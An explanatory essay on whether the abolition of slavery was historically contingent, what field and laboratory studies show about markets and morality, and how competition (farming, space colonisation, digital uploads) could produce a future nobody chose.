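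Opposing the slave trade now suited several groups for different reasons. Quakers wanted to strengthen their identity, and Evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable. Thomas Clarkson, the movement's most important organiser in England, was in his twenties and hoped to make his name. Kaufmann and Pape think many abolitionists saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish England, and cared more about redeeming their own country than about Africans.

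They also credit luck in forming coalitions. The three largest churches of Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, included only about 6% of adults by the mid-1830s. But the main parties were closely matched, and after Dissenters helped the Whigs win in 1832, they could demand emancipation in return.

Mixed motives did not make the abolitionists insincere. Gwee and Tan find that principled opposition to the slave trade was the main reason MPs voted to keep the expensive patrols. But many people had disliked slavery for decades without result, and their dislike became effective only when it was combined with ambition, religious rivalry and party politics.

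Brown's estimate of the odds depends on the outcome. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that from the standpoint of the eighteenth century the changes that led to abolition and emancipation were "very unlikely". In *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says that today's worldwide consensus against slavery was not inevitable, but he does not call it unlikely. He thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six.

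### MacAskill's argument and his critics

Abolition is MacAskill's main example of moral change in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He judges the long-term value of a change by multiplying its significance (how much good or harm it does on average while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether, and for how long, it would have been missing otherwise). Abolition was clearly highly significant, and it has lasted so far. The dispute is over its contingency. MacAskill asks whether it resembles electricity, which people were more or less certain to adopt once they had the idea, or neckties, which the world could easily have done without.

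He finds no steady historical trend towards free labour. After the Black Death, serfdom faded in western Europe but tightened in parts of the east. Several Chinese rulers tried to reform or abolish slavery, but it kept coming back until 1909. He also doesn't trust liberal societies to notice their own inconsistencies. From 1901, Mississippi ran Parchman Farm, a prison plantation where convicts picked cotton under threat of whipping, and the worst practices there ended only in the 1970s.

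MacAskill also points out that abolition spread in a single wave, largely from Britain. A visit to London inspired the founder of France's abolitionist society. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it eight years later. MacAskill concludes that slavery could have been widespread and legal in the modern world.

Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, says that almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But he notes that Brown emphasizes an unusual moment, while MacAskill emphasizes activists' choices. The difference matters to anyone hoping to imitate the abolitionists. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados, staged dramatic protests against slave owners half a century before the London campaign, and people mocked him. His courage was no use without the right moment, and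 once that moment came, somebody else might have done Clarkson's work.

A more hostile essay, Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, accuses MacAskill of misrepresenting Williams's argument to make it easier to attack. It notes that Robin Blackburn, a Marxist historian whom MacAskill cites against Williams, described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. This objection may conflate Williams's two claims, since Blackburn's book is mainly about how slavery grew and what it contributed to industry.

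The same essay criticizes MacAskill for mentioning the resistance of enslaved people only in passing. This omission matters more to the question of whether abolition was contingent, because enslaved people have a reason to rebel with or without an abolitionist campaign. The Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32 helped persuade MPs that slavery was a danger to the colonies.

Readers of MacAskill's book have also argued that machines would have made slavery pointless. Brown replied to 80,000 Hours that slaves have not only done heavy field work but also been servants, soldiers, officials and sexual captives, and he thinks the typical slave in history was a young girl or a child. Even in the fields, mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War. Mechanisation would have changed what owners did with slaves, but it is hard to see why it would have made them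 all give up owning people.

Brown was just as dismissive of the idea that wealth and education would have turned people against slavery. He pointed to ancient Rome and to the rich slave-trading nations of eighteenth-century Europe. These examples are good evidence against the view that wealth itself makes people kinder. They are weaker evidence against modernisation theory, which depends on ordinary people having schooling and security, because most people in Rome and Georgian Britain had little of either. Brown allowed that the best economic explanation would focus on the middle classes, who were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves. This is close to what Figueroa and Fouka found.

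### Never, later, or by another route

Without the British abolitionists, slavery might still be legal today. It might instead have ended later, or at about the same time by other means. Evidence for one of these possibilities may give little support to the others.

The best-supported view is that abolition would have come much later without the abolitionists. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. In 1824 Thomas Fowell Buxton, a leading abolitionist, would reportedly have been satisfied to see it end within seventy years. Even with British pressure, Ethiopia did not abolish slavery until 1942, Saudi Arabia until 1962 and Mauritania until 1980. A delay of fifty years would have been a catastrophe for millions of people, but it might have made little difference to the world in 2500.

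Abolition also came about in other ways. In the French colony of Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, enslaved people rose in 1791, won their freedom and defeated the army that Napoleon sent against them. Haiti looks like an exception to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Pennsylvania passed a law for gradual abolition in 1780, seven years before the London society began. It is less clear that either example would have spread. Haiti's revolution terrified slave owners elsewhere, Pennsylvania had few slaves and many Quakers, and neither had a navy like Britain's that could search ships across the Atlantic.

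For slavery to remain legal everywhere it once was, every one of these routes would have had to fail for two centuries. The twentieth century makes that a little easier to imagine. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, who at the peak made up a quarter of its workforce. MacAskill puts Soviet forced labour at six million people in 1946. Both countries had modern industry, so industry does not prevent forced labour from returning on a huge scale. But Allied armies ended the Nazi system within a few years, and Stalin's successors released most of the Soviet prisoners after 1953, so these cases give little reason to think forced labour would have lasted.

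Slavery has not disappeared. The International Labour Organization, Walk Free and the International Organization for Migration estimated that 50 million people were in modern slavery on any given day in 2021. About 22 million of them were in forced marriages, which historical counts of slaves usually leave out. The other 28 million, about 0.35% of the world's population, were in forced labour, including nearly 4 million whom governments had forced to work. By comparison, perhaps 20% of people in Ethiopia were slaves in the 1930s. The law has changed almost everywhere, but many employers and some governments still break it or find ways round it.

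One of Brown's main reasons for calling the antislavery movement contingent is that it had no precedent and no real counterpart at the time. But the British campaign spread so quickly that it left little time for another to arise independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in an industrialising world such movements start at random, once a century on average. The chance of seeing no second one in the eighty years after 1787 is then e^(−0.8), or about 45%. If they start only once in a thousand years, the chance is e^(−0.08), or about 92%. Seeing no second movement therefore only roughly doubles the odds that the rate is once in a thousand years rather than once a century. The thousands of years without a movement before 1787 are stronger evidence that such movements are rare, but the societies of that period had not industrialised.

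Later reforms cannot easily make up for the lack of independent cases. Brown argues that campaigners for women's rights in the nineteenth century drew their ideas and methods from antislavery, and that the American civil rights movement later helped make the gay rights movement possible. If he is right, counting these reforms as separate evidence for inevitable progress partly counts the same success several times.

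## Do markets make moral outcomes better or worse?

Markets can affect moral outcomes in two ways. Buying and selling may change what people care about, making them fairer to strangers or more willing to hurt them for money. Exchange may also produce good or bad results whatever the traders care about, as when a baker who wants only money feeds a town. So long-distance trade could have helped to turn people against slavery, as Haskell thought, even though the slave trade was itself long-distance trade. Markets could also improve people's lives without improving their characters.

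### Gentle commerce and its critics

Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce cures "the most destructive prejudices". Voltaire admired the London Stock Exchange, where Jews, Muslims and Christians dealt with one another as if they shared a religion and called only bankrupts infidels. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes both men in support of the *doux commerce*, or "gentle commerce", thesis. A merchant who cheats or insults customers of another faith will lose them, so he has a selfish reason to treat them well, and with enough practice he may come to do so sincerely.

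In 1982 the economist Albert Hirschman sorted rival views of market society into three groups. Some writers thought markets civilise people. Others thought markets destroy the trust and restraint they depend on, because people who learn to calculate their advantage in business start to do so everywhere. A third group thought markets were too weak to have much effect in countries where aristocratic habits survived. Hirschman saw that the civilising and destructive effects could happen at the same time.

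The philosopher Michael Sandel made a case against markets in *What Money Can't Buy* (2012). One of his examples is a group of Israeli day-care centres that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as a service they could buy, and they kept coming late after the centres dropped the fine. Sandel mainly objects to putting a price on things that people used to value in another way, so his argument does not imply that selling ordinary goods like shoes makes someone a worse person.

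The economist Andrei Shleifer argued in 2004 that competition can push people into unethical conduct without changing their values. Suppose two carpet makers each spend £9 on a carpet and sell it for £10. One cuts his costs to £7 by hiring children, and lowers his price to £8. The other would give up some profit to keep children out of his workshop, but he can't match that price without losing money, so he has to hire them or close. Shleifer also thought that competition might make behaviour more ethical in the long run, because it makes societies richer and richer people are more willing to pay for ethical conduct.

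### How people in market societies treat strangers

The best-known field evidence comes from a 2010 study by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues, in which about 2,100 people from 15 societies, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of a town in Missouri, played games with money. In the simplest game, one player receives a sum and decides how much to give to an anonymous member of the same community, who has no say. Henrich's team measured each community's involvement in markets by the share of its food that people bought rather than grew, gathered or hunted. When that share was 20 percentage points higher, players gave away roughly two or three percentage points more of the money. Players in a community that bought all its food would therefore be expected to give 10 to 17 points more than players in one that bought none, which is a large difference given that an even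 split is 50%. But markets may not have caused the generosity, since fairer communities may find it easier to trade.

In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the Harvard economist Benjamin Enke looked for the same pattern in the past, using a catalogue of folk tales from 943 pre-industrial societies. He measured the importance of markets by how many of 30 concepts, such as trade, money and profit, appeared in a society's tales, and he measured moral values in a similar way. Societies that scored one standard deviation higher on markets scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on helpfulness and sharing, 0.41 higher on trust, 0.40 higher on universal values and 0.44 higher on guilt, shame and anger. The pattern also held when he compared societies less than 100 kilometres apart.

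To test whether markets caused the difference, Enke used two geographic features that encourage trade. Some societies lived near ancient trade routes, and some lived where different kinds of vegetation meet, so neighbours had different goods to exchange. Markets predicted by these features were again associated with universal values, and the estimates were three to four times as large as the original ones. The increase could mean that the word counts are a noisy measure of markets, which would make the original estimates too small. It could also mean that trade routes changed morality in other ways, because missionaries and armies used the same roads as merchants.

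Enke admits that his method ignores context, so a tale about a man who refuses to share counts towards sharing. His measure of universal values also compares how often tales use words such as "justice" and "tolerance" with how often they use words such as "family" and "homeland". A society whose tales mention family less could therefore score higher without caring any more about strangers.

*Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco, 2023) compares people within the same villages, which avoids many of the differences between societies. The experiments involved 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents earn their living in the market economy and others still depend heavily on hunting, fishing and personal exchange. Each player rolled a die in private and reported the number, earning more for higher reports. Nobody could catch an individual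 liar, but honest reports average about 3.5, so a much higher group average shows that some people lied. In some versions, a lower report benefited someone else, either a fellow villager or an outsider.

According to Marginal Revolution, the market participants were honest, while the others cheated unless it would have hurt a fellow villager. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco checked that income, upbringing, family structure and religion did not explain the difference. But they did not assign people to their occupations, so honest villagers may have been more likely to find and keep paid work. In Italy, the sociologist Delia Baldassarri left stamped letters lying around, and strangers posted more of them in areas where market exchange was dominant.

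These results fit what Enke, in a review of the research, calls an emerging consensus that people develop the morality their way of making a living requires. A farmer who relies on his cousins needs them to be loyal, while a trader needs strangers to keep their word. In an article for the IMF (2025), Enke links universal values to historically looser kinship networks as well as to market exposure. He suggests that a growing share of humanity may adopt such values as trade reaches remote places. But if people's morality depends on how they make a living, they might lose these values once they no longer need strangers for their livelihood.

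### Mice, patients and medals

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) ran the most famous laboratory experiment on the other side. They offered students in Bonn a choice between €10 and the life of a mouse, after showing them a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. The experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. When people decided alone, 46% were willing to let the mouse die for €10 or less. When a buyer and a seller bargained over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed, 72% of sellers accepted €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that market interaction tends to lower moral values. In *Of Mice And Markets*, Faunalytics considers the finding important for animal advocates because people already trade animals as commodities.

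Another difference between the two conditions was that people who decided alone did so once, whereas buyers and sellers bargained for ten rounds. *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) separated the effect of repetition from that of the market by running each condition both as a single decision and as ten rounds. The study replaced the mouse with a leprosy patient in India. The experimenters would pay for the patient's operation, which cost 60 Swiss francs, unless participants took money for themselves. In the market condition, two people could divide 20 francs if they agreed on a split, but then the patient lost the donation. In the other condition, one person decided alone whether to accept each possible split. The main experiment had 604 participants, all students in Zurich.

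| Share willing to forgo the donation for 10 francs or less | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top-left figure with the bottom-right one reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. But the market makes no detectable difference when the number of rounds is the same, so repetition accounts for nearly all of the change. The samples are too small to rule out a market effect, since a true difference of ten percentage points in either direction would fit the single-decision results.

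Ten rounds probably didn't make people less moral, either. Following Falk and Szech, Bartling and colleagues classified each person by the lowest price she would accept in any round. Someone who wavers between 8 and 15 francs has one chance to say 8 in a single decision but ten chances in ten rounds, so this measure makes her look less moral after ten rounds even if she hasn't changed. On average, choices stayed stable from the first round to the tenth. Classifying people by their median price instead shrinks the effect of repetition, though 57% of both groups still accepted 10 francs or less. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treated one generous choice as permission for a selfish one later.

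Their experiment removes the best-known evidence that markets corrupt people, but it doesn't show that markets are harmless. In an earlier laboratory market, designed by Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao, many buyers paid extra for products that did not harm a third party. *Markets make us better people*, a post by the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, presents that study as a proper test of worries like Sandel's. Bartling and colleagues cite it as a reason to think that markets may still erode morals, because buyers cared less about the third party than people making a comparable choice outside a market.

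A single experimental design can mislead, so for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked independent research teams to design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and some could win a bonus by claiming more than a rival. In another, some participants received symbolic medals for their work, and everyone then decided whether to raise or lower other people's earnings.

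Across all the designs, competition made moral behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.14). This effect is so tiny that if someone picked at random one person who had competed and one who had not, the competitor would behave better about 48% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. The effect shrank to 0.07 when Huber and colleagues excluded four designs in which people had dropped out unevenly, and they found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other researchers had rated most highly.

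Results differed between designs by more than chance can explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.17 across designs. If those effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. A researcher who ran only one of these experiments could therefore easily have reported a moderate harm or a moderate benefit.

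### Why field and laboratory results seem to conflict

Much of the conflict disappears once Bartling and colleagues' result replaces Falk and Szech's, leaving a fairly consistent association between markets and fairness in the field and a very small harmful effect of competition in online experiments. The field studies and the experiments also measure different things. Henrich and Enke compare people whose communities have traded for different lengths of time or to different degrees, which may have changed what parents teach their children. Nearly everyone in a laboratory experiment grew up in a market society, and a session of about an hour can't undo the habits that a lifetime of shopping and paid work may have given them.

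The experiments also differ in who could be harmed. Field researchers usually study how people treat strangers who resemble possible customers or employers, whereas Falk and Szech studied how traders treat a mouse, which cannot become a trading partner. Zaki, Neumann and Baltiansky (2021) describe two opposing effects of markets. People must behave well to be chosen as trading partners, which can extend trust beyond their own group. But markets also encourage people to see one another as selfish, which can make a kind act look like a sales tactic. The first effect should be strongest among people who can choose other trading partners.

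Local norms also matter. In a large experiment with a varied sample of Germans, Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2020) found that most participants refused to make a trade that would cause real harm to outsiders. A significant share of buyers and sellers based their decision on what others did. The same market could therefore produce better conduct in a place where most people refuse harmful trades than in one where few do.

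Based on the field evidence, the gentle commerce thesis is somewhat more likely to be true than false, at least for how people treat other people, but that evidence is still mostly correlational. The experiments identify causes better but test only brief and artificial markets. They give little support to the fear that trading by itself makes people callous.

### What self-interest can achieve

Adam Smith observed that we get our dinner from the butcher, the brewer and the baker because they look after their own interests, not because they are benevolent. In the 1950s the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu gave general proofs of a precise version of this idea, now called the first theorem of welfare economics. Under this theorem, a competitive market that meets certain conditions reaches a *Pareto efficient* outcome, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming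 worse off.

The proof is short if people only exchange goods that already exist. Suppose everyone has bought the best bundle of goods they can afford at the market prices, and someone proposes redistributing the same goods in a way that makes Ann better off and nobody worse off. Ann could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it. Everybody else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought it and had money left over for something they wanted. So the new bundles together cost more than the old ones. But both sets of bundles contain the same goods at the same prices, so they must cost the same, and no such redistribution is possible.

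This argument is remarkable because it works even if nobody cares about anyone else. But it works only if buyers and sellers are too small to set prices and know what they are buying. There must also be a market for everything people care about, including goods delivered in the future, and a trade must affect only the people who agree to it.

Even when all these conditions hold, the outcome may be terrible. If one man owns all the food and enjoys owning it, a world in which everybody else starves is Pareto efficient, because feeding them would make him slightly worse off. The market responds to what people want only to the extent that they can pay for it. Animals and future people have nothing to pay with, and the theorem does not include them among its traders.

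### A third party who cannot pay

The experiment with the leprosy patient is a small example of a harmful trade. Two traders agree to divide 20 francs equally, and a patient loses an operation that costs 60. If the operation is worth at least what it costs, the result is:

10 + 10 − 60 = −40.

Both traders gain, and the group as a whole loses 40 francs' worth of benefit.

If the patient were rich and could reach the traders, self-interest would be enough to prevent this. She could offer them 21 francs to call off the deal. They would get 10.50 each instead of 10, and she would be 39 francs better off than if she had lost the operation. But if she has only 5 francs, the traders will turn her down even though her loss is just as great, because the price she can offer depends on how much money she has and not on how badly she needs the operation.

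The outcome now depends on the traders' consciences. If a trader gives the patient's loss a weight *w* compared with his own gain, and ignores the other trader's gain, he will refuse when 60*w* is greater than 10. He doesn't have to care about her as much as himself, since any weight above one-sixth is enough. Bartling and colleagues asked 62 participants about social norms, and 61 thought most others would call it inappropriate to take 20 francs at the patient's expense. Yet over half of the people who faced a single decision were willing to take some amount up to 20 francs.

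Markets can also increase harm without changing anyone's conscience, by helping the least scrupulous people find one another. About 42% of the participants would accept 10 francs or less. Suppose 100 such people are paired at random, and a pair trades only if both people would accept an even split, 10 francs each. About nine of the 50 pairs will trade, because 0.42 × 0.42 × 50 ≈ 9. If people can choose their partners, the 42 willing ones can form 21 pairs, and more than twice as many patients lose their operations. The number could rise much further if each willing pair could trade repeatedly.

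The Atlantic slave trade worked similarly. Sellers, shippers and planters all agreed to their bargains, while the captives had no say and no money to buy their freedom. Parliament's compensation to the slave owners resembles a rich patient's offer to the traders, except that taxpayers supplied the money. Parliament would not have paid it if nobody had cared about the slaves. Taxes, bans and compensation can all correct a market that harms outsiders, but only if someone with power wants to protect them. Most buyers of cheap meat, for example, bear none of the suffering on the farm.

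### Wealth and the overall good

Optimists can reply that self-interest has already led to an outcome that once looked just as unlikely. In their Forethought essay on convergence, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that hardly anyone in history has tried to make the whole world rich. People wanted wealth for themselves and their families, yet humanity is vastly richer than it was a few centuries ago. Perhaps people who want good lives for themselves will produce a near-best future in the same way.

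Moorhouse and MacAskill think hitting a narrow target without aiming at it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explained it. Trade helps explain how people pursuing their own interests can increase wealth, because two people who trade can both become richer. Even so, wealth did not grow through self-interest alone, since societies also needed people to write and enforce laws against theft and fraud. The overall good is not as reliably connected with what individuals want for themselves.

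On many moral views, creating additional happy people is good, but self-interested people may create too few because the happiness goes to those created, not to those who would bear the cost. They may also create beings whose lives are bad, such as digital servants, if they find them useful. Some people believe that wild nature and beauty can be valuable without being good for any individual. Strict egalitarians think that making rich people richer can make the world worse by increasing inequality, even if nobody loses anything.

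People can also misjudge their own good. The uses of money are usually obvious, but philosophers still disagree about whether a good life consists of pleasure, satisfied desires or something else. Even if pleasure were all that mattered, many people might refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a self-interested world with advanced technology could be enormously better than the present one, but they doubt that it would come near the best that people could achieve.

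Self-interested people might produce some valuable things because they are useful for other purposes. Anyone with ambitious plans will want knowledge, for example, and knowledge may be good in itself. But people tend to produce less of something when they want it only for its usefulness. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a woman who wants to own as many books as possible will probably end up with many more than a man who buys books because being well read is useful to him.

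On one view, self-interest might be enough to produce morally good outcomes. This view holds that the value of the world is the total wellbeing in it, and that goodness is a property of experiences which people can perceive directly. If this is right, someone who has an extremely good experience will tend to recognise that it is good and want more of it. As people explore what technology makes possible, self-interest should lead them all to seek the same kinds of experience, which would also be the ones that matter most morally.

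Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both assumptions but don't think anyone should be confident of either. Another problem for the view is that the best experiences may be so alien that no human could have them, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. People could then bring about those experiences only by creating other beings to enjoy them, which a purely self-interested person would have no reason to do.

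## Can competition produce a future that nobody chose?

A government can ban or tax a trade that harms outsiders, but competing governments have no authority above them. The farming villages and foraging bands of the Stone Age had none either. Without such an authority, competition can determine how people live even if almost everybody dislikes the result. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition moves the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.

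To decide whether a future was chosen, Assadi compares it with what the most powerful actors would have picked before the competition began. A compromise that leaves all of them a bit dissatisfied still counts as chosen. So does competition that people set up for a purpose, as when politicians compete for votes. An unchosen future can be good or bad under this definition. The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the case where competition permanently destroys much of the future's value.

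### How a thousand fish farms end up with nothing

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the basic problem in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay about competitive traps. He imagines a thousand fish farms that share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the pollution wipes out all their earnings. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each farm earns $700. If one owner then switches his filter off, he earns $999 and everyone else earns $699.

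He has gained $299 and cost the other farms a total of $999. Every other owner has the same reason to switch off, and if they all do, they will go back to earning nothing. In a collective action problem like this one, one actor gets the whole benefit of an action while a group bears at least part of the cost.

Conscience may not solve the problem. Once 700 farms are polluting, an owner who still runs a filter earns $1,000 − $300 for the filter − $700 lost to pollution = $0, while a polluter earns $300. The owners with filters go out of business first, and the polluters remain.

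The carpet makers Andrei Shleifer describes, who had to hire children or close, were in a similar position. A government can free firms from this trap by requiring filters or banning child labour. No higher authority can do this for states in an arms race, so each builds weapons to match the other's and both end up poorer and no safer. Civilisations around different stars would find it even harder to agree, because their messages would take years to arrive.

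Competition also does a lot of good. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that competition makes products cheaper and helps true ideas win in science. But the paper also warns that where safety slows growth, the most reckless companies and countries will grow fastest.

### Why farmers replaced foragers

Farming is Assadi's main historical case. It produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over land with foragers. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or became farmers. Assadi thinks most people would have rejected this if they could have chosen, since early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. Jared Diamond called agriculture the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

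A small difference in growth can produce this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 foragers and 1,000 farmers start out together, and that the forager population stays constant while the farmer population grows by 0.5% a year. After 500 years there are about 12,000 farmers and still 1,000 foragers. The farmers' poor health affects this calculation only if it kills them or stops them having children.

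Research on living foragers shows how competition can produce a future that nobody chose. Abigail Page and colleagues (2016) studied the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom have settled down and begun to farm. The settled women had more illness in their families and lost more children, but they had so many more births that they still had more surviving children.

The archaeological evidence on health has become more mixed since the two reviews Assadi relies on, from 1995 and 2009. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. People from the early farming period were about 3.8 cm shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them. The gap shrank to about 2.8 cm after the researchers allowed for ancestry, and could then have been due to chance.

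Jay Stock and colleagues (2023) studied several regions and found that in some, people had become shorter before farming began. In the Levant and China, where people domesticated their own crops over a long period, height stayed roughly stable. Height is only a rough guide to health, and even damaged bones are ambiguous, since a person has to survive an illness for some time before it marks the skeleton.

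Ancient DNA has strengthened the case that farmers displaced foragers, at least in Europe, where descendants of Anatolian farmers replaced or absorbed most of the local foragers. But the first farmers of the Near East were descended from local foragers, so competition explains the spread of farming better than its origin.

The farming case is good evidence that a way of life can spread whether or not it makes people healthier, but weaker evidence that almost nobody would have chosen to farm. A forager thinking of her grandchildren might well have refused. If she had also known about the vaccines and hospitals that farming eventually made possible, she might have agreed, which is one reason not to assume that an evolutionary future is bad.

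### Frontiers and outsourced minds

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked how colonists would behave if civilisation spread through space with no central control. Colonists who reach a new star decide how long to stay, how many ships to send on and how fast to send them. After a hundred stars, a lineage that takes 90 years to get from one star to the next will be 1,000 years ahead of one that takes 100. Slower colonists will arrive at stars that the leaders have already used. They can't overtake the leaders to restrain them, because nothing travels faster than light.

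Robin Hanson's "Burning the Cosmic Commons" argues that once colonists have spread across enough stars, the fastest will hold the frontier, even if hardly anyone in the original civilisation cared about speed. Colonists who stop to enjoy what they have found will fall behind. The title refers to the resources that the leaders would burn to stay ahead.

The argument assumes that colonists pass their habits on to the next generation and that the original civilisation cannot bind them before they leave. Assadi suggests that AGI might weaken the second assumption. An AGI system need not die, can correct errors in its own memory and could restore an earlier version of itself if its goals drifted. A civilisation might be able to hold colonists to an agreement by entrusting its rules to such systems and sending them on the ships.

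The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two other cases in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Both involve uploads, which are digital minds copied from human brains. An upload can copy itself in minutes, so selection could change a population of uploads far faster than it changes animals.

In one of Bostrom's cases, uploads that do nothing but work displace those that spend time on humour, games, love and art. These activities may have helped our ancestors advertise their health and intelligence, but an upload might be able to prove its quality more efficiently, for example by paying an auditor to inspect it.

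In his other case, uploads outsource parts of their thinking. An upload might stop doing its own arithmetic because a specialist program does it better, and later hand over other mental tasks for the same reason. If this goes far enough, the economy may consist of efficient programs that trade with one another but have no conscious experience. In a later book Bostrom called such a world a "Disneyland with no children", a phrase that *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes in its account of how people could gradually lose control of society.

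Consciousness would disappear in this way only if it used resources and brought no competitive benefit. Nobody knows whether this is true. If intelligent work requires the kind of processing that produces experience, selection would preserve both. Assadi compares useless mental features to the feet that whales' ancestors lost when they no longer needed them, but digital minds might still need consciousness.

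Uploads also show why an evolutionary future can be hard to undo. Competition may change what the actors want as well as what they do. If people gained the power to choose their future only after a long period of competition, that competition would already have shaped the values they used to choose.

### Isn't modern life full of uncompetitive choices?

Much of what people do today is plainly not what ruthless competition would select. Assadi notes, for example, that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it might strengthen their economies. Constitutions and religions also keep, for centuries, features that give them no obvious competitive advantage, and most people in rich countries have fewer children than they could afford.

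Assadi agrees that choice and imitation now matter more than selection, but he gives two reasons why this may not last. The first comes from Hanson's essay *This Is the Dream Time* (2009), which argues that our era is unusual because wealth has grown faster than population. People far above subsistence can keep habits that don't help them survive. Hanson expects our distant descendants to live much closer to subsistence, and to look back on us as people who could act on strange beliefs without suffering for it.

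Wealth can't grow at today's rates for very long by historical standards. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would be about 10^86 times its present size. The observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support about a million economies the size of today's. Once growth stops, a rising population would leave less for each person.

But this requires population to keep rising, and birth rates are now falling in most countries. Hanson's argument therefore depends on some group continuing to have many children and passing the habit on, which is plausible over thousands of years but not certain. People could also agree to limit births, though the limit would have to cover everyone, since a group that ignored it would gradually outnumber the rest.

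Assadi's other reason is that technology now changes too quickly for selection to eliminate less competitive practices. Generals proverbially prepare for the last war, which is a mistake only because war changes. A country with an inefficient law may prosper for fifty years, and by then new technology may have made the law irrelevant. If technology stopped improving, the most competitive practices would have time to spread everywhere, and nothing new would displace them.

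This argument is a fair answer to anyone who infers from the freedom of modern life that competition has permanently lost its power, but it doesn't show that the freedom will end. Both reasons depend on growth or invention eventually slowing down, so we can't conclude much from them about the next century. People may also find a way to control competition before any slowdown happens.

### Three ways out

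Assadi thinks three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between many actors, or a strong advantage for defence over attack. The people displaced by farming could hardly have arranged the first two. According to *The Choice Transition*, the remaining barriers to choosing humanity's long-run path differ only in degree from those that people have already overcome in projects such as eradicating smallpox.

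A world government would be the only body with a right to use force anywhere in human civilisation, including any settlements in space. It could forbid practices that nobody wants but that help their users win. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argues that one is bound to arise because people and groups struggle for recognition and war between states becomes ever more destructive. The growth of political units from foraging bands to empires and superpowers fits his prediction. But Assadi points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time left before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

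States might give up power voluntarily, though today's international bodies can rarely compel them to do anything. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can deny help with civilian nuclear power to a country that seeks a bomb, but it can't use force. One state might instead conquer the rest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to, say, 95%.

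The comparison is too generous. Britain's economy had to grow about 17 times as much as the rest of the world's to make that jump. The same relative growth would take a country from 15% of world output to about 76%, and to reach 95% it would have to grow more than 100 times as much as the others. Even 95% might not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but much more than a twentieth of its political influence.

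Real fishers have solved a problem much like the one facing Alexander's fish farms. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a starting spot by lot and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used such cases to show that shared resources can survive without a government or private owners.

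States have managed something similar with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they face two obstacles that Alanya's fishers could largely avoid. First, states hide information from each other. The United States can't easily prove to an enemy that its nuclear forces would survive a surprise attack without revealing how to destroy them. Second, states can't bind themselves to keep their agreements. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war over some land. Giving that country 60% of the land would spare both a war, but it could then use what it had gained to demand the rest.

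Technology might help countries verify and enforce treaties. Cryptography could let a state prove one fact about its weapons without revealing others, and countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that AI diplomats could broker deals that human negotiators would miss. But technology can also help countries cheat. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write software for checking that a country was dismantling nuclear warheads, with a hidden flaw that would help the country cheat. The winning program looked innocent but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead.

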